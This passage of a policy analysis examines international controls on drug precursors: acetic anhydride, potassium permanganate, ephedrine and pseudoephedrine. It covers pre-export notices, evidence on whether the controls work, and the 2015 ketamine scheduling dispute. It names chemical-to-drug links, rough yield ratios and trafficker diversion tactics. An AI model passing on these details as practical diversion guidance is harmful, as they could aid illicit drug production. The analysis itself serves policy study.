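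Overdose deaths are the outcome that matters most, and the early figures are discouraging. The Commission listed NPP and ANPP in 2017, and by 2021 the American death rate from fentanyl was almost four times its 2016 level. Deaths might have risen faster without the controls, but two listings seem unlikely to have had much effect on a market that grew so quickly, particularly when traffickers could still obtain ANPP by the hundred kilograms.

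The UN Information Service reported in February 2026 that synthetic drug overdoses had since fallen by 27 percent in the United States and 17 percent in Canada. The Board cautioned that it was "too early to assess" whether the decline would last.

A fentanyl shortage could explain why overdose deaths fell in two neighbouring countries at about the same time, since a disruption of their common supply would affect both. But both countries had also made naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, much easier to get, and the number of people at risk may have shrunk because so many had already died. A shortage should make street fentanyl weaker or more expensive, and wider access to naloxone would not, so data on purity and price would help to distinguish between those two explanations.

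Even proof of a shortage would not show that Article 12 caused it. The American figure seems to refer to the fall between 2023 and 2024. If so, nearly all of that fall came before 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone entered Table I. The 2022 listings, national controls in China or police action against producers could each have contributed, and overdose totals alone cannot show how much.

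## Acetic anhydride: controlling a chemical that industry uses in bulk

Acetic anhydride has lawful buyers throughout the chemical industry, whereas fentanyl precursors have almost none. Heroin makers use it to convert morphine into heroin. Its lawful uses include making aspirin, paracetamol and some plastics, according to the United Nations' *UN Narcotics Commission Commends Progress Made in Meeting Drug Control Goals* (2001). Indian customs guidance on the legal website TaxGuru also lists photographic film, wood preservatives and modified starches.

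Long before 1988, acetic anhydride was a standard example in debates about the "best endeavours" clause of the 1961 treaty, according to the United Nations (1998) Commentary. A country with no chemical or pharmaceutical industry could supervise every import without much trouble, but a country with large industries would find this impracticable. A drum of the chemical can therefore be suspicious in one country and routine in another, so a single worldwide rule is bound to suit some governments badly.

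### How much heroin makers need

INCB reported that in the year to 1 November 2024, 28 exporting countries gave notice of acetic anhydride shipments totalling about 0.8 billion litres to 88 countries and territories. World production is larger, because these notices exclude what factories use in the country where it was made.

Heroin production uses a tiny part of this. INCB estimated that turning Afghanistan's 2023 opium harvest into heroin would have taken between 12,000 and 67,000 litres of acetic anhydride. The range is wide partly because nobody has good recent information on the efficiency of Afghan laboratories. The 2023 harvest was 95 percent smaller than the previous one, after the Taliban banned opium poppy in April 2022. The table applies the ratio implied by INCB's estimate, roughly 0.5 to 1.8 litres per kilogram of heroin, to two larger quantities.

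| Source of heroin | Heroin (tons) | Acetic anhydride needed (litres) | Share of notified trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2022 | 350–580 | 175,000–1,020,000 | 0.02–0.13% |
| Afghanistan, 2023 | 24–38 | 12,000–67,000 | 0.002–0.008% |
| Myanmar, 2023 | 64–160 | 32,000–280,000 | 0.004–0.035% |

Only the litres figure for Afghanistan in 2023 comes from INCB. The other two rows assume the same ratio, which may not hold in Myanmar, and all three rows use 2023–24 trade as the denominator. The table also omits other heroin-producing countries and the illicit laboratories that use acetic anhydride to make amphetamine and methamphetamine. Even if including them doubled the total, illicit demand would be well under one percent of trade.

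Under Article 12(4), the 0.1 percent of acetic anhydride output that goes to crime matters a great deal, because it could supply a country's entire heroin industry. A test based on that share would exempt the chemical. Legitimate use, the other 99.9 percent, matters when governments choose the controls. INCB's *Precursors* explains that chemicals with so many legitimate uses "cannot simply be prohibited", and that governments have to keep them available while trying to prevent diversion.

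Acetyl chloride, which is on INCB's surveillance list, is a possible substitute for acetic anhydride, but heroin makers do not seem to use it much. In ten years of annual returns to INCB, only five countries reported seizing any. Iran seized by far the most, 26,300 litres, and the only seizure in the 2023 returns was 17 litres in the Netherlands. Perhaps acetic anhydride has never been scarce enough to make switching worthwhile. National controls on acetyl chloride in Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan may also have discouraged its use.

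### The move to Table I in 2001

Acetic anhydride and potassium permanganate, which cocaine makers use to purify their product, both started in Table II. The Board began to review their placement in 1999, when governments were already exchanging notices about both chemicals. According to a European Commission regulation, a resolution of the UN General Assembly's special session in June 1998 allowed parties to request these notices. Many exporting and transit countries were also sending them voluntarily.

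In 1999 a group of governments started Operation Purple, which tracked international shipments of potassium permanganate, another common industrial chemical. INCB's *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2001) counted the operation as a success and described plans for a similar programme for acetic anhydride. That programme, Operation Topaz, would also investigate seizures to find out where the chemical had left lawful trade.

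According to the United Nations, the Board's main argument for moving the two chemicals to Table I was that notices, which were already common, would become compulsory whenever an importing country asked for them. The Board started this process itself, which it did not do for 4-piperidone. It sent its notifications in May 2000, and the Commission voted on 20 March 2001.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 44 to none to transfer acetic anhydride and 40 to none to transfer potassium permanganate, according to its *Draft report* (2001). Switzerland abstained both times. Each decision needed 36 votes, and the second had only four to spare because 12 of the 53 members did not vote. INCB had noted a few months earlier that Switzerland was the only major trading country still outside the 1988 Convention, though it already applied equivalent controls.

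The change was modest for companies. An exporter had to give its government the details of a shipment early enough for the government to send a notice, and many exporters were already doing so. Operation Topaz had started on 1 March 2001, nearly three weeks before the vote. The United Nations did not expect the change to obstruct legitimate trade.

A European Union directive implemented the Commission's decision, but the EU list reproduced by EU Monitor has both chemicals in Category 2. The strictest controls apply to Category 1, where the EU puts designer precursors. The UN table makes no such distinction, and INCB's *Red List* (2026) still includes acetic anhydride in Table I alongside the fentanyl precursors.

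### What happens to a pre-export notice

By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked for pre-export notifications. The exporting country's authority enters the planned shipment in PEN Online, and its counterpart in the importing country can then look into the buyer and reply.

The treaty sets no deadline for that reply. The notice must arrive before the export, but the exporter does not have to wait for an answer, so in practice the importing authority must reply by the dispatch date to stop the goods from leaving. After that, it has to intercept them on the way or at the border. Exporting countries told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in 2001 that the system needed timely feedback to work, and INCB was still asking importing governments for it in its report for 2024.

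In the year to November 2024, importing governments objected to 101 of the 2,239 notices for acetic anhydride, mostly for administrative reasons. That was 4.5 percent, up from 3.9 percent the year before. Across all listed chemicals, governments later released most of the shipments they had objected to if they found no evidence of a crime. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of attempted diversion, and an increase may just mean that officials have become stricter about paperwork.

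Data on shipments that governments stopped for good would be more useful, but little exists. Only nine governments included stopped shipments in their annual returns for 2023, and they had again stopped them mostly for administrative reasons. INCB knew of other shipments that governments had stopped on evidence of possible diversion but had not reported.

Traffic across the whole system may not have grown at all from 2024 to 2025, since the published counts for 2024 differ. UN News (2026) reported more than 34,000 shipments for 2025. INCB's presentation to industry gave nearly 28,000 for 2024, but its annual report counted about 34,400 notices in the year to 1 November 2024. INCB's two counts must have been made on different bases, because the presentation gives 32,000 tons for all the chemicals measured by weight, while the annual report gives more than 33,000 tons for potassium permanganate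 alone.

INCB's figure for the share of notices that recipients have viewed covers all notices since 2006, so it does not describe current practice either. In 2024 INCB was mainly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities opened their notices irregularly or not at all.

Like the fentanyl precursors, safrole, an oil from which MDMA can be made, has little legal trade. In the year to November 2024, governments gave notice of almost 30,000 litres of it, more than 100 times the amount in previous years. Nearly all of it was in one shipment to a country that had not been a major importer. The order stood out, and INCB confirmed with the governments concerned that it was legitimate. The same quantity of acetic anhydride would attract no attention, because the average notice for that chemical covers about 357,000 litres. That is more than five times the highest estimate of what Afghan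 heroin makers needed in 2023.

### How acetic anhydride leaves lawful trade

According to INCB, there have been few attempts to divert acetic anhydride from international trade in recent years, and most known diversions have been from domestic trade and distribution. Pre-export notices have probably contributed to this, because a front company that orders from abroad now risks a check by the government of the country where it claims to do business. It can avoid a notice by buying from a local distributor.

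A notice can reveal a fictitious importer or a permit used several times, but it is much less useful against a real company that orders more than its product requires and sells the surplus. The United Nations Commentary describes firms that do this willingly and others that traffickers intimidate into doing it. Such a company has a genuine use for the chemical, and a surplus of a few thousand litres would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in a large plant's consumption.

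Smugglers avoid the system entirely by using concealed compartments, bypassing customs posts or bribing officials. Some have hidden acetic anhydride behind loads of glacial acetic acid, a related chemical that is not in the tables. Traffickers also stockpile chemicals when supplies are good, so an interception may not visibly affect drug production for some time. Unlike a computer chip, which might have a serial number, a seized litre has none, so investigators tracing its origin depend on labels, paperwork and suppliers' memories. The origin of the 4,230 litres that Pakistan seized near the Afghan border in 2023 remained unknown.

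Theft requires no false paperwork. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took a tank container with 27,000 litres of acetic anhydride. Authorities later recovered 15,000 litres and large amounts of solvents, and INCB alerted its network of national contacts. The other 12,000 litres were still missing when INCB published its report. Investigators could not establish which drug the thieves meant to make.

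This one container held more acetic anhydride than the 23,695 litres that all governments together reported seizing in 2023. At INCB's ratios, the missing part alone would be enough for roughly 7 to 24 tons of heroin. Yet the container held only about 0.003 percent of the year's notified trade, so its loss would not have shown up in any aggregate statistic. A better pre-export notice would not have helped either. The useful safeguards were physical security and a prompt report of the loss. The United Nations Commentary recommends that governments require companies to report losses and disappearances, identify their buyers and keep records.

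Article 12 leaves such domestic rules largely to each government, so most known diversion now happens where the treaty is least specific. INCB has responded by helping governments identify which of their industries make, use or handle the relevant chemicals. This takes some work for acetic anhydride because it is used to make products as varied as aspirin, plastics and starch.

Seizure data do not show clearly whether diversion as a whole has fallen. INCB noted a significant worldwide increase in acetic anhydride incidents from the beginning of 2016, but the quantities that governments report seizing have fallen since 2018. The Taliban's ban must have reduced demand for the chemical, but the decline in seizures started four years earlier. Better controls or less police work could explain the decline. INCB warns that seizures generally reflect how active the authorities were at the time.

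### Potassium permanganate and the quality of cocaine

There is more evidence on potassium permanganate, because a shortage should be detectable in the drug. Water companies use the chemical to purify water, and others use it as a disinfectant or bleach. Cocaine makers use it to oxidise impurities. If they could not get enough of it or a substitute, more of the cocaine on the market would be poorly oxidised.

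American government chemists test how oxidised seized cocaine is, and INCB reported that less than 1 percent of the samples they examined from 2023 seizures in the United States were only moderately oxidised or not oxidised at all. More than twenty years after the oxidising agent moved to Table I, cocaine makers were evidently still getting as much of it as they needed. They may have paid more for it or taken greater risks, which the tests do not measure, but the controls had not created a shortage severe enough to change the product.

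Where they get it is less clear. Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, the three countries that grow coca, account for less than 1 percent of world imports of potassium permanganate, or under about 330 tons a year. In 2023 the three countries seized around 147 tons, including more than 139 tons that Colombia seized in 281 incidents. If all of it had come from lawful imports, traffickers would have diverted the equivalent of at least two fifths of a year's supply, plus anything police missed.

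INCB has little information about these seizures, but what it has suggests that the chemical came from inside the country where police found it. Traffickers make some of the potassium permanganate themselves from manganese dioxide or potassium manganate, neither of which is in the tables, but the amounts that Colombia seized in 2023 would have yielded only a little over 5 tons. Some may also come from neighbouring countries as undeclared imports. The rest of South America imported 1,243 tons in the year to November 2024, and three of those countries gave notice of exports totalling 11.2 tons. On the available evidence, neither source accounts for the seizures, so a large part of the illicit supply is unexplained.

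Cocaine makers have also learned to buy other chemicals less often. They dry used solvents with calcium chloride and reuse them, which gives suppliers and officials fewer chances to notice a laboratory from its orders.

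## Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine: protecting medical supply, and what controls achieved

Consumers can lawfully buy pseudoephedrine to relieve a blocked nose, whereas the lawful buyers of acetic anhydride are factories. Drug companies use ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in decongestants and in bronchodilators, which open the airways, according to INCB's *Invitation to participate in the Operation "Pseudonym"* (2024). Illicit laboratories use both substances to make methamphetamine.

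In the year to 1 November 2024, exporting countries gave notice of lawful shipments of almost 1,700 tons of pseudoephedrine and 102 tons of ephedrine, bound for 179 countries and territories. INCB reported that governments seized just over 15 tons of the two substances in 2023. That is equal to less than 1 percent of the lawful trade, and some of what they seized had never been in lawful trade.

### Medicines outside the tables

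Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine have been in Table I since 1988, but a disputed exemption for medicines in Article 12(14) has prevailed in practice. INCB itself now describes medicines containing either substance as outside international control, and it can only encourage governments to treat them like the raw material. A ton of pseudoephedrine powder requires a pre-export notification if the importing country has asked for one, but the same ton pressed into tablets does not. Some governments send notices for tablets anyway, but others do not, so INCB has an incomplete picture of the lawful trade.

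Traffickers have taken advantage of this. Governments seized almost 1.8 tons of pseudoephedrine preparations in 2023, more than four times the 2018 figure. Australia seized 440 kilograms of that in 298 seizures, an average of about 1.5 kilograms each. Most of it came from Malaysia and India.

American law once had the same gap, and Congress closed it in stages. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes them. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but left out tablets. A 1993 law restricted over-the-counter ephedrine products. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules for larger sales of medicines containing the precursors, with an exception for blister packs. In 2000 it lowered the sales threshold to 9 grams but kept the exception. After each law, methamphetamine makers switched to whatever remained unregulated.

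### Annual legitimate requirements

An annual legitimate requirement is a government's estimate of how much of a precursor its country lawfully needs to import in a calendar year. INCB (2006) suggested a system of such estimates, and the Commission then asked governments to supply them for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine, P-2-P and a precursor of MDMA, and, as far as possible, for medicines containing these substances. By November 2024, 185 governments had provided at least one estimate.

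INCB publishes the estimates, and UNODC's *Legitimate needs for chemicals* tells officials to check them before authorising an export. If an order would take a country's imports for the year above its estimate, the exporting government has reason to query it. INCB calls the estimates a "yardstick", and the treaty does not oblige an exporter to refuse such an order. The United States goes further domestically, where the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026) sets annual limits on how much ephedrine and pseudoephedrine companies may make or import, with allowances for medical need, industry, research, exports and reserve stocks.

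In January 2024, France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, both as raw material. The order should have been easy to stop, because Libya had no legitimate need for either substance in that form. Both companies involved also appeared to be new to the trade. The quantity was not absurd in itself, since 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine makes about 8 million ordinary 60-milligram doses, or little more than one for each Libyan.

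The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected within the time France had allowed. By then France had received an email confirming the order, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, and had released the goods. The shipment never reached Libya. INCB believes that someone diverted it within the European Union, where trade between member states counts as domestic and generates no notices. The precursors disappeared even though the estimate was correct and the importing government answered in time.

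Estimates can also be wrong. Romania's requirement for raw ephedrine rose from 1 ton in 2021 to over 8 tons in 2022. A 3-ton export to Romania would have been three times the country's estimated annual need in 2021, but well within it a year later. In 2023, authorities in four countries broke up a criminal group that had made and distributed at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. A Romanian company had supplied the group with medicines designed so that the precursors could be extracted quickly. Romania then cut its requirement to zero. INCB thinks the earlier increase may have reflected the company's own demand. Governments base their estimates partly on what companies say they need, so a dishonest company can inflate the figure that officials use to judge its orders.

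Even an accurate estimate does not prevent a manufacturer from leaving the drug out of the medicine. An Indian company made 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan that were each supposed to contain 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, but chemists tested samples and found none. The authorities arrested the company's director on charges of diverting 475 kilograms, the amount the capsules should have contained. Import records for the raw material would have looked normal, and patients would have received ineffective capsules.

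Many estimates are old. A figure remains valid until the government sends a new one, according to INCB's annual reporting form, *Form D*. In the 2024 reporting round, only 84 countries and territories updated or reconfirmed an estimate. More than 45 had fallen behind on updates, and some figures were over ten years old. Several governments had also claimed needs far above what they imported, which could let a diverted shipment pass unnoticed. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that INCB has asked governments to enter "zero" if they need none of a substance. The request is sensible because a blank gives an exporting official no grounds for doubting an order.

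### The American supply disruption of 1995

In mid-1995 the American government abruptly cut the supply of methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared the methamphetamine market and its effects on health and crime before and after the cut. The data came from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
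|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
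| Methamphetamine use among arrestees | Fell 55% | – |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | – |

This is the best evidence that precursor control can reduce drug use. The change was sudden, and measures from hospitals, treatment programmes and police all moved in the same direction. A gradual change in fashion among drug users would not easily explain so large a fall in purity.

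An analyst with only the street price would have dated the recovery from the shortage more than a year too early, because the price per gram returned to its old level while the drug was still heavily diluted. The same amount of pure methamphetamine therefore still cost more than it had before the shortage. When purity was lowest, a user needed 4.5 grams to get as much methamphetamine as one gram had contained before.

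The main weakness is that the evidence comes from a single event, with no unaffected market to compare it with. Dobkin and colleagues later described the 1995 disruption and the Australian heroin shortage that followed the Taliban's poppy ban as probably the largest and most abrupt cuts in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. They warned that such cases may be of little use for predicting the effect of ordinary enforcement. A modest shortage might mainly discourage casual users, who cause less of the harm.

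### Limits on cold medicine in American shops

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg therefore studied a more typical measure. Methamphetamine makers had turned to cold medicines from ordinary shops, and 35 states restricted sales between 2004 and 2006. Those states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or locked up. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchasers. Federal rules extended similar limits to the whole country in 2006.

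Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare each state after its law took effect with other states during the same months. They also allowed for each state's existing trend. They needed this comparison because police had begun to find fewer laboratories in early 2004, before most of the laws took effect. In a simple national before-and-after study, the whole decline would have appeared to result from the laws.

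The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by about 36 percent. The fall was 32 percent for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time and 54 percent for those that could make two to eight ounces. The estimated fall for larger laboratories was 22 percent, which was not statistically significant. Production capacity within a state fell by about 26 percent, or 17 percent assuming no effect on larger laboratories.

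The controls seem to have had little effect on methamphetamine users. The estimated change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 per gram to a rise of $2.89, against an average of $49, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. Purity rose slightly, if anything. The researchers also found no change in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in drug arrests. They concluded that people were getting methamphetamine made in other states or abroad. American officials estimated that laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds had supplied only about 35 percent of consumption in 2004, and imports from Mexico were rising.

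These data could have missed some effects. If logbooks helped police find a larger share of laboratories, the true number of laboratories fell by more than the recorded number. Drug tests are a crude measure of consumption because they detect any use in the previous three to five days. Halving the dose would shorten that period by only 9 to 12 hours, so many people could have cut down without much effect on the results. A comparison between states also cannot detect an effect that reached all of them at once, such as a price rise throughout a national market caused by the first state laws.

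The fall in the number of laboratories was still worthwhile, because home production is dangerous and leaves toxic waste. Neighbours benefit when it stops, even if nobody nearby uses less of the drug.

### What the other evaluations add

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu had also reported in 2003 that the mid-1990s cut in methamphetamine supply reduced drug-related harm for a time, as Dobkin and colleagues acknowledge. Cunningham's team later also studied controls on chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine. Giommoni, in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve of the team's studies and reported that regulation was associated with lower drug purity, fewer seizures, and less demand for treatment and hospital care.

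A time-series study of this kind tests whether a regularly recorded figure, such as monthly hospital admissions, departs from its earlier trend when a regulation begins. It can detect a sharp change that an annual average would hide, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of the regulation from that of anything else that happened at about the same time, such as a series of arrests. This is a problem in the United States, where several precursor laws took effect within a few years of one another.

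A broader search of the literature found less favourable results. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies published between 2003 and 2023, 23 of them on methamphetamine and 20 on the United States. Of the 37 interventions they evaluated, 14 were effective and 23 were not.

That is a success rate of 38 percent, but it is not the probability that the next regulation will work, because the count gives a minor change in shop rules the same weight as the loss of a major supplier. The regulations varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one average effect. Much of the evidence may also come from one source, since Cunningham's twelve studies would make up almost half of the 26 if the review included them all.

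There is little evidence from outside North America. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had long dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no sign that regulation had reduced methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the trade. Regulation can easily put small producers who depend on local pharmacies out of business, which may leave the market to groups that can smuggle precursors in bulk. The study cannot prove that the controls caused this shift, but the results of the American retail laws were similar, with fewer small laboratories and no shortage of the drug.

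### The cost to patients and pharmacies

Researchers have measured the harm from methamphetamine much more carefully than the inconvenience of controlling its ingredients. Dobkin and colleagues note that the American laws burdened manufacturers, shops and people with colds, and that some states had passed or proposed laws requiring a prescription for the products. A purchase limit delays most customers by a few minutes, while a prescription requirement may mean they have to see a doctor or lead them to go without.

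How much this matters depends on whether another medicine works as well. In 1996, a retailer told the Los Angeles Times (*Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*) that there was "no good alternative" for people with colds and allergies. Shops had a commercial reason to say so, but the lack of a good substitute would weigh against control under Article 12(4).

Governments sometimes decide that their controls are too strict. In April 2024, New Zealand stopped requiring a prescription for cold and flu medicines containing pseudoephedrine. Customers can now buy them after talking to a pharmacist, who must record their name and address. The border restrictions have not changed. Egypt has put more of the burden on pharmacies, which it can close temporarily for breaking its dispensing rules.

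### From ephedrine to P-2-P, and partly back

Shortages of ephedrine did not end methamphetamine production, because producers can start from P-2-P instead. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* describes growing reliance on P-2-P and related chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After some of these chemicals also came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. In Mexico and Europe, P-2-P and related chemicals are still the main precursors.

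The return to ephedrine looks smaller in absolute terms. Total seizures of methamphetamine precursors fell by 85 percent between 2014 and 2024, so ephedrine's two-thirds share of the 2024 total equals only about a tenth of all the precursors seized in 2014. Over the same period, seizures of methamphetamine itself tripled. Precursors are evidently reaching laboratories without being seized, and UNODC attributes part of the change to larger operations and moves to countries with weaker controls.

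Some producers have avoided chemical suppliers by extracting ephedrine from the ephedra plant, which grows in Afghanistan. Customer checks at pharmaceutical companies cannot prevent this. In 2023, Dutch authorities at Rotterdam seized 2 tons of ephedrine from Afghanistan that had been labelled as talcum powder, and INCB reports that the ephedrine came from the plant.

Winkelman (2018) reports that amphetamine use in the United States began to decline in the mid-2000s, when governments restricted precursors, but that a supply of cheap, very pure methamphetamine then grew. Deaths from psychostimulants, the drug class that includes methamphetamine, rose by more than 250 percent between 2008 and 2015. The retail limits probably did not cause the mid-2000s decline, since Dobkin and colleagues found no effect on use. Controls in Mexico might have contributed, or the timing might be a coincidence.

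The 1995 study would be difficult to repeat today. Midgette and Reuter (2024) complain that the federal government makes little effort to collect systematic data on drug markets, and they want it to restore researchers' access to its price and purity records.

### When cutting off an input reduces the output

The 1995 disruption worked because it removed a large part of the supply before methamphetamine producers had arranged a replacement. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine suited this approach because making them takes a complex industrial process. Production was therefore concentrated in relatively few places, and methamphetamine producers who lost a supplier could not easily make the chemicals themselves. The shop restrictions of 2004 to 2006 affected a source that served only part of the market, and larger methamphetamine producers were already able to fill the gap.

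American evidence suggests that a successful cut in supply affects price for about four months, and purity and hospital admissions for up to eighteen. Halving admissions even for part of a year spares many people serious harm and gives a government time to expand treatment. But the evidence gives little reason to expect a permanent fall in production.

Controls can cut supply a second time only if they cover the source producers have switched to, and each new source tends to have more legitimate customers than the last. American lawmakers first controlled bulk powder, which hardly anyone buys, and eventually controlled boxes of cold tablets. By then the controls affected millions of households, while the largest methamphetamine producers could buy elsewhere.

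## Ketamine and cannabis: how far a scientific assessment binds a political vote

The Commission agreed with the Board in the precursor votes of 2001, 2017 and 2024, so those votes did not test the rule that the Board's assessment is "determinative as to scientific matters". Disputes over the drugs themselves have tested similar rules. In 2014 China asked the Commission to control ketamine, an anaesthetic that the WHO wanted to keep out of the treaties. In 2020 the Commission accepted only one of the WHO's proposed changes to the control of cannabis.

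### The rules in the three treaties

The table draws on the treaties and on UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide that the Commission's secretariat prepared.

| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty | 1988 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the substance | WHO | WHO | The Board |
| Force of the assessment | The Commission can only accept or refuse the change that the WHO recommends | "Determinative" on medical and scientific matters | "Determinative" on scientific matters |
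| Can the Commission list a substance against expert advice? | No | Disputed; the guide's answer is yes | The treaty does not say |
| Votes needed | More in favour than against | 36 of 53 | 36 of 53 |
| When a decision takes effect | On receipt of the notice | 180 days after the notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Interim controls before the vote | Possible | Possible | No provision |

The experts have the most power under the 1961 treaty, even though it does not call their views determinative. Under that treaty, the Commission can reject a change that the WHO recommends but cannot substitute a different one. Under the 1971 treaty, it can choose a stricter or lighter schedule than the WHO proposed and weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. According to the guide, it must still accept the WHO's findings and may not rely on competing medical or scientific opinions.

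Both the word "determinative" and the two-thirds majority date from the Vienna conference that adopted the 1971 treaty. *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), an article in the UN's *Bulletin on Narcotics*, compares the final text with a draft by the 24 governments then on the Commission. The draft set no special majority, so an ordinary one would have been enough. The 71 governments at the conference gave the experts' findings more formal weight but made it harder to add a drug. They also let a party refuse some of the controls on a newly added substance if it applied a minimum set. The 1988 treaty copied the wording on experts and the two-thirds majority, but not this partial opt-out.

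The same conference overruled the WHO on particular drugs. The draft's lists followed the WHO's recommendations, but governments struck six substances from the lightest schedule, including the tranquilliser diazepam (Valium), and moved phencyclidine (PCP) to a stricter one. Although the new clause was not yet in force, the governments that wrote it evidently did not think expert advice on a drug was decisive.

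### China's proposal on ketamine

Ketamine is on the WHO's list of essential medicines. Doctors can inject it where they lack the equipment and trained staff for anaesthetic gases. It is the only anaesthetic available for essential surgery in most rural areas of developing countries, according to UNGASS on Drugs' *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* (2015). People also take it for its hallucinogenic effects, mainly in more developed countries, as Global Drug Policy Observatory's *Ketamine under international law* notes. China regarded illicit domestic production as a growing problem.

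In March 2014 China proposed ketamine for Schedule I of the 1971 treaty, the strictest of its four schedules, which forbids all use except for science and "very limited medical purposes". The WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent specialists, had considered ketamine at three earlier meetings. It reviewed the drug again that June and advised against any international control, because abuse did not appear to pose a sufficient risk to public health on a global scale. It added that countries with a serious problem could adopt their own controls but should keep the drug readily available for surgery.

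When governments met in January 2015 to prepare for the vote, they disagreed about whether the Commission could hold one. Some thought the WHO's advice had settled the question. Others thought the treaty required them to weigh that advice against all other considerations. On 6 February the Commission's secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which replied twelve days later.

### Can the WHO veto a listing?

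In the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015), the Office concluded that the Commission could list a substance against the WHO's advice, provided that it first considered all the factors in the treaty. The Office reasoned that the treaty has no clause on what happens when the WHO recommends no control, and that it gives the power to add substances to the Commission and, on appeal, to the Economic and Social Council, not to the WHO. The Commission must also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so it would neglect its duty if it refused a proposal solely because of the WHO's advice. The Office also noted that the Commission had rejected several WHO recommendations in the early 1980s and so had not felt bound by them. It stressed that its view was not definitive and that governments might read the treaty differently.

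A commentator at Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute agreed, pointing out that medical and scientific matters are only two of the six kinds of factor the treaty names. A veto would also let the secretariat of an international organisation override the votes of governments. The commentator nonetheless opposed listing ketamine, arguing that the economic and social factors supported the WHO's conclusion.

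The case for a WHO veto rests mainly on the UN's official Commentary on the 1971 treaty, published in 1976. According to the Commentary, if the WHO finds that a substance lacks the dangerous properties described in the treaty, and therefore recommends no control, "the Commission would not be authorized to place it under control". The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation critical of drug prohibition, used this passage in *The ketamine controversy, continued* to argue that the WHO decides whether a substance passes a threshold, and that the Commission has discretion only if it does. In its view, governments may choose a different schedule for a substance that passes, or refuse to list it, but they may not list one that fails. The institute's *Extended Fact Sheet on ketamine scheduling* argued that even putting the proposal on the agenda for a vote broke the treaty.

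The Commentary supports this argument less than it first appears to. The treaty requires the WHO to make two findings before it recommends control. The first is that the drug causes dependence and affects the nervous system in certain ways, or that its abuse and ill effects are similar to those of a drug already in the schedules. The second is that abuse of the drug is, or is likely to become, a public health and social problem "warranting" international control. The quoted passage deals with the first finding, on the drug's properties. The WHO concluded that ketamine's abuse was too small a problem, and did not deny that the drug had those properties. Elsewhere the Commentary acknowledges that the Commission may add a substance against a WHO recommendation, as UNGASS on Drugs concedes. The two statements are consistent if the WHO's finding about a drug's properties binds the Commission but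 its recommendation does not. The Office of Legal Affairs could have argued this instead of setting the Commentary aside.

Supporters of a veto can reply that the treaty also entrusts the finding about public health to the WHO. That is their best argument, and it depends on whether the finding is scientific. Researchers can measure how many people abuse ketamine and how badly it harms them. But whether that harm justifies a worldwide treaty control that would do some harm to surgical patients also depends on how much weight one gives each group, so it is hard to call the question purely medical.

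The Office's argument from past practice is weaker. Everyone agreed that the Commission could refuse to control a drug that the WHO wanted controlled, so its refusals in the 1980s did not establish a power to control a drug against the WHO's advice. The closer precedents favour the WHO. In 1991 it advised removing a substance from the schedules, and the Commission did so unanimously. Later that decade Spain proposed scheduling whole families of chemicals related to drugs in the two strictest schedules. The WHO supported adding only the stereoisomers of Schedule I drugs, which have the same atoms as those drugs, joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. The Commission added these and took no action on the rest.

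The Netherlands had objected to Spain's plan because the WHO would no longer examine each substance individually. The same objection applies to the precursor esters that the Commission listed in 2024 without any reported seizures. By then, governments were more willing to accept chemical similarity as evidence, at least for substances with no lawful use.

The Commission never had to choose between the two readings. On 4 March 2015 China changed its proposal to Schedule IV, the lightest schedule under the 1971 treaty, and then suggested postponing the matter. Nine days later the Commission agreed by consensus to postpone it and to ask the WHO and others for more information, according to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the fifty-eighth session* (2015). AVMA's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine* reports that the WHO's experts then advised against control again. In its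 2020 guide, UNODC adopts the lawyers' view that the Commission can list a substance against WHO advice.

The voting rule probably did more to protect ketamine from scheduling than the word "determinative" did. The proposal needed 36 votes, so any 18 members could have defeated it by voting no or abstaining, and China had already met broad opposition.

### Two industrial chemicals refused on the same day

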